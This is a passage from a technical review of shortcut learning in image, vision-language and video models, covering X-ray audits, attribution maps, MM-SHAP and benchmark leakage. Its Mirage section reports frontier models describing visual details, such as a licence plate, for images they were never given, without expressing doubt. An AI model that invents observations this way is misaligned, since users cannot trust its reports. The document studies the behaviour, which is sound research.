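| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | about 1 in a million | 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image's shoulders moved to the top corners | about 1 in 76,000 | just under 1% | 4 of 1,000 |

A marker the size of a few letters moved the model's output from near certainty to about 50%. This is good evidence that markers affect the output, and it doesn't rely on the maps being accurate. But the positive image stayed clearly positive without its marker, so the model also used other information for that diagnosis, and the swap doesn't show whether that information was medical.

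Shortcuts may also raise the external scores. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks reached AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on the other dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier that detects sex will keep some of its accuracy on the external one. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, since about half of the performance disappeared in the external test and the classifiers used patient position, which also differed between patients with and without COVID-19 in the same way in both datasets. But it is an inference, because nobody measured how much of the remaining half came from cues like sex or position.

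The audited models were also reconstructions. Physics World reports that researchers usually published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so DeGrave and his colleagues built and audited hundreds of versions. Their result therefore applies to a common way of building these models, and a particular published model could have been better or worse.

### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

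Adebayo and colleagues start with an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether an explanation method could alert her to this.

To test this, they used knee X-rays, photographs of dog breeds, and hand X-rays sorted into five age categories. They added one of three artefacts to the training images of a single class: a tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on those of children before puberty.

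They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They added the artefact to images that the model had assigned to some other class, and defined the spurious score as the fraction that the model switched to the artefact's class. They called models scoring above 0.85 "spurious" and models scoring below 0.1 for all three artefacts "normal". Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a normal model could still use some other shortcut in the data.

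They tested four attribution methods, but not SHAP. Integrated gradients was the closest to SHAP. The others were plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; and guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals while tracing the output back to the pixels.

To compare two maps, they used a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

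| Maps compared | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut: spurious model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown shortcut: spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: normal and spurious models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
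| False alarm: normal model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it and the image contains it (first row), but they also highlight it when the model doesn't use it (last row). In the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Someone who concluded from those maps that the normal model relied on the tag would be wrong.

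The second row simulates an engineer who has only untagged images. A high value means that the two models' maps look alike, so nothing would alert her. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from these results that the methods don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The guided backpropagation results support this. For the other three methods, the similarity was weak on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, so the maps differed. The difference wouldn't help the engineer much, because she has no normal model to compare with, and a strange map of an untagged X-ray can't show her a tag. Still, it leaves their conclusion open to dispute, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which evaluates explanations differently, argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

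A model's reliance on the blurred background was harder to detect with any of the four attribution methods, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The study also covered two other kinds of explanation. One was concept activation, in a version named TCAV, which starts from examples of a concept the user chooses, such as images with a tag. It finds the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the concept, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the attribution maps, but it struggled with the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. This is weak evidence that the models look the same, but it means the test wouldn't have flagged the spurious models.

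Training-point ranking uses influence functions to estimate which training images most affected a prediction. For an image with the artefact, more of the top-ranked training images had the same artefact when the model relied on it. Users can detect the shortcut this way only if they pick an image with the artefact and notice what the top-ranked images share. The ranking can also be falsely reassuring, because those images belong to the same class too, which makes it look sensible.

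### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers with the help of explanations. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others weren't, and all rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
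|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew about possible shortcuts gave the spurious model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who hadn't been warned. This is fair if "worked" means that people rejected the model, but the explanations still had some effect. Unwarned people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both at 4. Training-point ranking seems to have made people doubt both models equally.

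### Why both results can be true

DeGrave and colleagues had advantages that the engineer with the arthritis model lacks. They already knew from the external test that something was wrong. They had images from both sources, so they could see that the markers differed, and they knew which parts of a chest X-ray radiologists use. The shortcuts were also mostly visible and confined to small areas, the same conditions under which attribution maps worked for Adebayo and colleagues.

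The false alarms also change how to read the COVID-19 maps. If a map can highlight a tag that the model ignores, a highlighted marker is only a reason to suspect that the model uses it. The swap is stronger evidence because it changed the marker and measured the effect on the output. An auditor who already suspects a marker can run that test without a map, so the map is mainly useful for suggesting which markers to test.

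Attribution maps are much less useful for shortcuts that cover the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests for such shortcuts with "detectives", networks that respond to one kind of cue, by checking whether they can separate the two classes in a real dataset. It reports that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Like the hypothesis-only classifier for SNLI, this test can show that a shortcut is available but not that a given model uses it.

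An attribution map would have trouble showing such a shortcut because it shows which regions of an image the model is sensitive to, but not which property of those regions it is responding to. A model that relied on contrast could produce a map that highlights the lungs, which would reassure a radiologist. A clean-looking map is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, and weaker still if the auditor's sample contains no images with the shortcut.

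Both problems persisted after the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, describes shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models and notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

### Removing patches from vision transformers

More recent work doesn't require knowing the shortcut, but it does require knowing where the relevant evidence is. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, study transformers that cut an image into 196 square patches and treat each patch as a token. The researchers remove one token at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then compare patches inside a hand-drawn box around the object with patches outside it.

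Older image networks take a complete grid of pixels, so masked regions must be filled with something, and the model can react to the filler. Removing tokens avoids this problem because a transformer can process a shorter list of them. *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, includes an example in which an older network classified a masked corgi as a doormat and a masked panda as a soccer ball, while the transformers still classified both images correctly.

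A patch's Shapley value averages its contribution over all the orders in which patches can be added, and the fall in confidence is its contribution when it is added last. Computing only this contribution takes 197 runs of the model per image, far fewer than a Shapley estimate would usually need. But like any test that removes one cue at a time, it misses the shortcut in models like the constructed model A, which answers correctly with either cue alone. It could also miss a large watermark, because removing one patch leaves the rest of the watermark visible.

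Kang and colleagues summarise each image with two ratios. One divides the average influence of the patches outside the box by the average influence of those inside. The other uses only the most influential patch on each side, which makes it better at catching small cues such as watermarks. A ratio above 1 means the model relies more on what is outside the box.

They tested three models with the same architecture on the validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They left out 11,221 images in which the box covered nearly everything. On the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly, the 2025 version reports these averages:

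| Training method | Average influence, outside ÷ inside | Largest influence, outside ÷ inside |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (trained with labels) | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| DINO (learned first without labels, by matching another network's outputs) | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MAE (learned first without labels, by filling in hidden patches) | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The training method therefore made a large difference on the same images, and learning without labels didn't consistently help. These figures don't show whether removing a patch raised or lowered the model's confidence. In the 2026 version, a patch has positive influence only if removing it lowers confidence, so the values may differ.

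The method found cues that nobody had specified in advance. In some photographs, the most influential patches covered a watermark. But many high ratios have explanations other than shortcuts. For the supervised model, the average ratio for the largest influence was highest for space bars (4.99), hockey pucks (3.84) and ping-pong balls (3.35). These objects can be as small as a single patch, and the rest of a keyboard is reasonable evidence that a key is a space bar. Some boxes were also wrong or incomplete. Kang and colleagues accept that the ratios measure reliance on anything outside the box, which is only a proxy for reliance on shortcuts.

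The opposite error, counting a shortcut inside the box as relevant evidence, is more serious for an auditor. A model's use of a hospital tag printed over the lungs would lower the ratio, as would its use of contrast within them. A blurred background lies outside the box, but each blurred patch may appear unimportant because removing it leaves all the others.

Kang and colleagues also compared their scores with GradCAM, a heatmap method. Removing the 20 patches that their method ranked highest lowered the supervised model's confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for GradCAM's top 20. The comparison favours their method because their scores rank patches by the same change in confidence that the test measures.

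Finally, they fine-tuned the three models to classify breast masses and used the outline of the breast as the relevant area. In some images, the influential patches lay outside the breast, for example in fat tissue on the chest. These are selected examples and provide the same kind of evidence as the highlighted corners in the COVID-19 maps. Showing that the models generally depend on that tissue would require editing it across many images and comparing the effect with that of random edits, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

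## Image questions answered from the text

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and can sometimes answer without using the image. If "two" is the most common answer to "How many ...?" in the training data, a model that always answers "two" will often be right. SNLI had the same weakness, because models could often answer without using the premise. Researchers use the term unimodal collapse when a model accepts several kinds of input, or modalities, but effectively relies on one.

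The obvious test is to remove the image and see how far accuracy falls:

$$V = \text{Acc}(\text{image}, \text{text}) - \text{Acc}(\text{no image}, \text{text}).$$

In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) accept that a small drop can indicate collapse, but argue that the size of the drop doesn't reliably measure how much the model uses the image. If a model misreads the image and answers wrongly, it will probably be wrong without the image too. The drop is then zero, even though the image may have caused the error.

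The drop also fails when the task is to judge whether a caption fits a picture. Suppose a model compares a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat and correctly reports a mismatch. If we delete the picture, the caption has nothing to match, so the model reports a mismatch again and $V$ is zero, even though the model used the picture the first time.

The result can also depend on how the researcher removes the image. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested SmolVLM, a small model, on choosing actions from pictures of a road. The model still chose the same action on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the picture, but on only 10% when there was no image. The first result suggests that the model ignores the picture's content, while the second suggests that it depends heavily on the picture.

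### How MM-SHAP works

MM-SHAP measures changes in the model's output instead of its accuracy, so it also works on wrong answers. It has four steps:

1. Cut the image into patches, and treat each patch and each text token as a feature. Parcalabescu and Frank chose the patch size so that the image had about as many features as the text, which usually meant 16 patches.
2. Hide random subsets of the features, by setting a patch's pixels to zero or replacing a text token with a mask token, and record the model's output each time. The output might be the probability that a caption matches the image.
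3. Estimate each feature's Shapley value $\phi_j$ from these outputs. For $p$ features, the method uses $2p+1$ subsets, or 81 for a typical input with 40 features.
4. Add up the absolute values for each modality and divide by the total.

With $\Phi_T$ for the text and $\Phi_I$ for the image, the last step is

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|, \qquad \text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}.$$

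The image's share, V-SHAP, is the remainder. Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute values because they want to know whether a feature affects the output in either direction.

Suppose three models are each given a chest X-ray that shows pneumonia and the two-word question "Pneumonia present?" The image has two patches, one showing the lung and one showing a hospital tag. The output is the probability of answering "yes".

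| Feature | Model uses the lung | Model uses the tag | Tag works against the lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "present" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lung patch | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Tag patch | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| **Image share** | **50%** | **67%** | **67%** |

The model that uses the tag has a higher image share than the one that uses the lung. In the last column, the tag patch misleads the model, and its value exactly cancels the lung patch's. The image's share still rises from 50% to 67%, because taking absolute values counts the tag's misleading contribution as extra image use.

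In a similar example, Parcalabescu and Frank gave the model LXMERT a picture of a phone with a false caption that mentioned a keyboard. The part showing the phone raised the match score when it should have lowered it, and this counted towards the image's share like any other contribution.

Taking absolute values also counts estimation errors as contributions. If a patch has no effect, its estimate might come out as 0.02 or −0.02, and either error adds 0.02 to the image's total. If the estimates were only noise, each modality's share would be close to its share of the features, which is near 50% because of how the patch size is chosen. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the number of subsets has very little effect on averages over a dataset. Even so, a share near 50% is weak evidence that a model uses both modalities.

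### Why a modality's share isn't evidence of relevance

Even if the Shapley values are exact, a high image share doesn't show that the model used the right part of the image, which is the problem in the X-ray example. If an image contains relevant evidence $r$ and a shortcut $s$, its total is $|\phi_r| + |\phi_s|$. A total of 0.40 could come entirely from $r$, entirely from $s$ or from any mixture, and the image share would be the same.

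A high text share doesn't show that the model used a shortcut. The text includes the question, which a model has to read to answer legitimately, and may also include wording that gives away the answer. To separate legitimate use of the text from shortcuts, someone has to mark which features are relevant, as Kang and colleagues did by drawing boxes around objects.

There is also no correct share to compare a result with. Parcalabescu and Frank use 50% as a baseline and expect the two modalities to contribute equally, on average, when a model matches captions to images, but they don't claim that a model must always rely on both equally. Because the score is a ratio, the image's share can change even when the model's use of the image doesn't. If each word's value in the first column of the table doubled to 0.20, the image share would fall from 50% to 33%, although the lung patch would contribute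 as much as before.

### Collapse in either direction

Earlier studies had disagreed about which modality these models neglect. One swapped in unrelated images or captions and found that text mattered more, while another deleted parts of the input and found that images mattered more. Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to six models: LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, each trained further for a different purpose. They used two sets of questions about images (VQA and GQA), a task of matching images with captions, and VALSE, a benchmark of false captions that differ from the true one by a word or phrase.

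Which modality contributed more depended on the model. On VALSE, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for the ALBEF versions. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that collapse can go towards either modality, but "collapse" is a strong word for these figures. Even at the most extreme averages in the study, 35.5% and 66.7% text, one modality got only about twice as much credit as the other.

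One VALSE test shows that a known shortcut can leave the text share almost unchanged. The test checks for models biased toward small numbers, which are common in training data, by putting small numbers in the false captions and larger ones in the true captions. LXMERT picked the true caption 69.2% of the time on an ordinary test with small numbers, but only 42.6% of the time on this one, which is worse than guessing. Its text share only fell from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank count this stability as a strength, because the score is meant to measure how much a model relies on each modality, whether or not it answers correctly. That is reasonable, since the model presumably had the same bias in both tests, but it also means that the text share does not reveal the bias.

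These models are old, and they judged or classified inputs instead of writing answers. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to four generative models with 7 billion parameters each. A generative model produces its answer one token at a time, so they computed the features' shares for each output token and averaged them. The text share for answers to VQA questions was between 85% and 97%. When the models explained their answers, the text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower, so the image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers.

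Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the models' training or the wording of the tasks causes this reliance on text. The text share was still 90% to 96% for three of the models on a version of GQA with weaker language cues, which suggests that such cues don't fully explain it. Some of the reliance may be legitimate, because a model can't answer a question that the masking has removed.

### Benchmark scores without the images

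In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) returned to the simpler test of removing the images, using much stronger models. They gave Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from three medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). The prompts still referred to the images and didn't mention that they were missing.

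On a separate set of 200 questions with no images, the models tested described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, claimed to read a Texas license plate. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Across the six benchmarks, the models' average mirage scores were 70% to 80%.

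For three of the models, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions each one answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. Converted to percentages, the accuracies without and with images are:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8 → 61.5 | 44.9 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9 → 65.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 37.9 → 77.8 |
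| MMMU-Pro | 47.9 → 76.0 | 49.6 → 68.0 | 44.6 → 81.0 |

Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the improvement from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro's results contradict this on two benchmarks. It scored 32.1 without images on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9 without images and gained 39.9 points.

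The mirage score also gives credit for lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, so flipping a coin would get about half of them right. For a model that scores 70% with images, coin flips alone would produce a mirage score of 71%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the chance score $c$ from both accuracies:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}.$$

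For a 3-billion-parameter model, the correction lowered the ratio from 0.83 to 0.27 on the BLINK benchmark and from 0.85 to 0.66 on MathVerse. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so $c = 0.2$, and the correction lowers GPT-5.1's score from 67% to 52% and Gemini-3-Pro's from 49% to 31%. The corrected scores are still substantial for a test of visual understanding, although some of the success may come from legitimate reasoning about the patient's written history.

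### The text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On a held-out test set, it outperformed all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions.

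Like the hypothesis-only classifier for SNLI, this small model shows that the text contains enough clues for a very high score, but not that the frontier models used those clues. It learned them from 100,000 examples in the same style, and the frontier models scored lower.

Other benchmarks depend more on their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered accuracy on the basic version of each question by 34 to 61 points. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller drop in average accuracy across 28 models, from 35.5% to 21.0%. Without the images, only 9.2% of responses acknowledged that necessary visual evidence was missing.

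Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. On all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tried, GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. They infer that the usual check misses some of these questions, which is sound because the model got more right from the text alone when it wasn't told to guess. They also infer that the model works differently when it behaves as though an image is present. The support for this is weaker, because the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason and they didn't examine the model's internals.

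To remove the leaks, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of the three models in the table had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% to 26% of each benchmark. But this method would also delete many sound questions because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 = 49\%$ of the questions. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the remaining questions only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

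### What models do when the image is there

A model that can answer without the image might still use the image when it has one. It would then resemble the constructed model A, which answers correctly with either of two cues. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and they leave the internal mechanism to future work.

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on altered images. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture, accuracy fell to near chance without the image, so the models needed it. The researchers then blacked out the object in pictures that contained it. Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of answering "yes" fell only from 96% to 90%. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object, which also hid its outline, lowered the rate to 74%. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, the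 model still answered "yes" 35% of the time, and an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, did so 63% of the time.

The first result is ambiguous, because a black shape on a baseball player's hand is a reasonable clue to a glove. The replacement test is more convincing, since the correct answer had changed to "no". It suggests that the models often infer an object from the rest of the scene. An image share couldn't reveal this, because the rest of the scene is also part of the image.

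In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of two models while the image was present. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if it objected that the image was missing. To reduce differences in wording, they paired responses to lightly rephrased versions of the same question about the same image. Linear probes on the residual stream predicted the label with 57% to 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the response text reached 45% to 67%.

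The activations therefore contain some information about whether the model would have answered the same way without the image. This doesn't show that the model ignored the image, because a model that read the answer from the image but could also have guessed it from the text would get the mirage-like label. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false internal picture, and say that testing this will require interventions such as ablation or activation patching.

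### Planting shortcuts to test the scores

Researchers can test a modality score by planting a shortcut and checking whether the score detects it. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Modality Decides?* for their own method, counterfactual modality attribution (CMA), and several others.

CMA uses generative models to search for realistic edits to the image and text that change the model's prediction. It then runs the model on the four combinations of original and edited inputs. Let $v$ be the log-odds of the original prediction, with the listed modalities in their original form and the others edited. The method computes

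$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing).$$

CMA also reports a separate number for the interaction between the image and the text, which distinguished models A and B. It then compares the three numbers with those for a reference group of inputs and flags the most unusual cases for a person to review.

For the first test, Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a short text record. In 2% of the inputs, a small mark in the corner of the image gave away the digit 0. In another version, a line of text gave away the digit in 2% of the inputs. For the second test, they used 2,182 radiology studies from a collection called OpenI and added a hospital marker to the image in 6% of them, always with the label "abnormal". The percentages of cases that CMA flagged at three thresholds were:

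| Planted shortcut | Strict (0.05) | Medium (0.10) | Loose (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: none (false alarms) | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Digits: mark in the image | 86.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Digits: line of text | 61.9 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
| Radiology: none (false alarms) | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Radiology: marker in the image | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |

The detection rates cover only cases in which the model verifiably followed the shortcut against contradictory evidence. This is a fair test of whether the method detects shortcut use, but it doesn't show how well CMA works on ordinary benchmarks, where the shortcut and the real evidence usually point to the same answer. The samples were also tiny, with at most 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the radiology studies. A method with a 25% false-alarm rate would still have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms in 10 cases.

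MM-SHAP did worse than guessing on the same test, with AUCs for separating shortcut cases from clean ones of 0.438 on the digits and 0.360 on the radiology studies. It also often misidentified the dominant modality. For a classifier trained to use only the image, it gave the image 45% of the credit on average and ranked the image first for only 28% of inputs. InterSHAP, which also reports the interaction separately, detected the shortcuts about as well as CMA, with AUCs of 0.985 and 1.000 against 0.987 and 1.000, so CMA's generated edits added little to detection.

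The edits were more useful for finding the shortcut within the image. In one radiology example, removing the hospital marker changed the prediction from abnormal to normal, while editing only the text left it unchanged. Hasić and colleagues agree that knowing the dominant modality isn't enough to tell relevant evidence from a shortcut, and a person still has to judge what the edit removed.

CMA's flags also depend on the shortcut being rare. In clean radiology studies, the text received 72% of the attribution on average, so a case in which the marker pushed the image's share to 78% stood out. If most of the images had carried a marker, a high image share would have been normal and CMA would have been unlikely to flag it. The differences between hospitals in the COVID-19 X-ray collections were common shortcuts like this.

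## Video and music questions: how much each input counts

Modality scores are harder to interpret when one input has many more parts than another. MM-SHAP avoids this by cutting an image into about as many patches as there are text tokens, but a video model may receive 180 frames and a ten-word question. Pollard and Wray therefore report two scores for each input, one for the input as a whole and one for its average feature. They also treat the question and the answer options as separate inputs, because a model might choose between the options without using the question.

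They tested six open models on multiple-choice questions: 50 from EgoSchema (three-minute first-person videos) and 60 each from HD-EPIC (kitchen videos), MVBench (clips averaging 16 seconds) and LVBench (videos of about an hour). The features were frames and words, and the value function was the model's logit for the letter of the correct answer. They ran each model on 5,000 masked versions of every question. The samples are small because all the experiments together took about 7,200 hours of GPU time.

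### Whole inputs and average features

Modality Contribution (MC) is an input's share of the total absolute Shapley value, as in MM-SHAP, but with three inputs instead of two.

Per-Feature Contribution (PFC) first averages the absolute values within each input and then compares the averages. If input $m$ has $n_m$ features with Shapley values $\phi_i$,

$$M_m = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in m} |\phi_i|, \qquad \text{PFC}_m = \frac{M_m}{\sum_k M_k}.$$

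Suppose a model receives 100 frames that each matter a little and 10 words that each matter five times as much:

| | Frames | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 100 | 10 |
| Average absolute value | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total absolute value | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **MC** | **67%** | **33%** |
| **PFC** | **17%** | **83%** |

The video dominates on MC and the text on PFC. Both results are correct, because MC describes the video as a whole and PFC describes a typical frame.

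Pollard and Wray present their method as independent of an input's length, but PFC can still depend on how many frames we sample from the video. If we double the number of frames and each new frame nearly duplicates its neighbour, the two might split the credit, leaving 200 frames worth 0.01 each. MC would stay at 67%, but the video's PFC would fall from 17% to 9%, even though the model relies on the video as much as before.

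MC has a different problem, because it counts estimation errors as contributions and more frames mean more errors. If 100 frames had no effect but their estimates were off by 0.005 on average, they would add 0.5 to the video's total and give it 33% of the credit in this example.

### What the six models used

These are the results for EgoSchema. An even split between the three inputs would give each one 33%.

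| Model | Frames | Accuracy | MC: video | MC: question | MC: answers | PFC: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 20% | 9% | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 36% | 20% | 36% | 44% | 51% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 56% | 11% | 18% | 71% | 30% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 72% | 15% | 15% | 70% | 16% |
| LongVA | 128 | 48% | 12% | 13% | 75% | 7% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 70% | 30% | 14% | 56% | 14% |

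Pollard and Wray conclude that every model except VideoLLaMA3 underuses the video as a whole, and that individual frames count for less than words. The first conclusion mostly holds. On HD-EPIC, the video's MC was 9% to 19% for four models, 34% for InternVideo and 36% for VideoLLaMA3. The second holds less consistently, since InternVideo's frames accounted for more than half of the PFC on EgoSchema and HD-EPIC.

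VideoLLaMA3 is an exception only on MC. An average EgoSchema question has about 133 words, including the options, so if every frame and word counted equally, VideoLLaMA3's 180 frames would get about 58% of the credit. They got 30%, so a typical frame counted for less than a typical word. VideoLLaMA2's 16 frames got 11%, almost exactly an equal share. The number of frames doesn't fully explain VideoLLaMA3's result, though, because LongVA had 128 frames and its video got only 12%. *VideoLLaMA 3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training as "vision-centric", with an emphasis on high-quality pairs of images and text. That might be the reason, but nobody has tested it.

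The choice of value function may also have inflated the text's share. The logit for the correct letter can rise because the model has found the answer or because the logits for all the letters have risen together. Blanking the options could lower every letter's logit without changing which one is highest, and the change would still be attributed to the options. Pollard and Wray got similar shares when they repeated the analysis with the logits of the wrong answers, as would happen if the logits moved together. Using the difference between the logits of the right and wrong letters would have removed this shared change.

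### Hiding a whole input

Pollard and Wray also hid each input completely and measured the change in accuracy. These are the results for the two most accurate models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Video hidden | Question hidden | Answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema, LLaVA-Video | 72 | −26 | +4 | −58 |
| EgoSchema, VideoLLaMA3 | 70 | −26 | −6 | −48 |
| HD-EPIC, LLaVA-Video | 35 | −12 | −5 | −17 |
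| HD-EPIC, VideoLLaMA3 | 35 | −5 | −7 | −23 |
| MVBench, LLaVA-Video | 65 | −23 | −7 | −28 |
| MVBench, VideoLLaMA3 | 65 | −33 | −8 | −40 |
| LVBench, LLaVA-Video | 42 | −7 | −12 | −32 |
| LVBench, VideoLLaMA3 | 48 | −20 | −8 | −18 |

On EgoSchema, both models still got about 45% right without the video, compared with 20% for guessing, so the text alone helps them answer some of the questions. Hiding the question had surprisingly little effect. Pollard and Wray suggest that the task is closer to matching a video with a description than to answering a question. If so, the models are taking a shortcut that uses the video, and a high video share would not reveal it.

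The shares don't predict these losses well. LLaVA-Video's MC on EgoSchema was 15% for both the video and the question, but the model lost 26 points when the video was hidden and none when the question was hidden. VideoLLaMA3's video share was twice as large, yet it also lost 26 points without the video. On HD-EPIC, its video share was again about twice LLaVA-Video's, but it lost fewer points than LLaVA-Video did. The samples are so small that a difference of a few points is only two or three questions, but if the shares measured dependence on the video, they should have predicted the losses better.

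The values of individual frames do contain some information. VideoLLaMA3's accuracy rose by 7 to 15 points when Pollard and Wray hid only the frames with negative values, and fell by 2 to 12 points when they hid only those with positive values. This test is partly circular because they calculated the values from the correct answer's logit, and so used the answer to choose which frames to hide.

A person would often struggle to see why certain frames had the largest Shapley values. For a question about the Jack of Spades, a frame showing the card had a value close to zero. In another video, nearly identical frames had very different values. Pollard and Wray also asked Gemini to rank the frames by relevance, and its rankings barely correlated with the Shapley values. They infer that the models often focus on irrelevant frames.

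That may be true, but noise could produce the same pattern. VideoLLaMA3 has over 300 features on EgoSchema, so 5,000 evaluations cover only about 16 orders if each order restores the features one at a time. Pollard and Wray checked that 5,000 was enough on FrozenBiLM, which has only 10 frames. Gemini's ranking of 180 frames isn't a reliable standard either, because many of the frames are nearly alike.

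### Adding wrong answers

Pollard and Wray also added 5, 10, 15 or 20 wrong options taken from other questions. As they added more, the PFC of the answers fell and the PFC of the video and the question rose. With ten extra options, hiding the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's EgoSchema score by 40 points instead of 26. They conclude that simply adding options makes the video contribute more.

The video's PFC may rise partly because adding ten options lowers the average value of an answer word. The extra options triple the number of answers, and most of the new words probably have little effect. VideoLLaMA3's original PFCs on EgoSchema were 14% for the video, 40% for the question and 46% for the answers. If the answers' average fell by two-thirds and nothing else changed, the video's PFC would rise to $14/(14 + 40 + 15.3) = 20\%$ without any frame having a larger effect.

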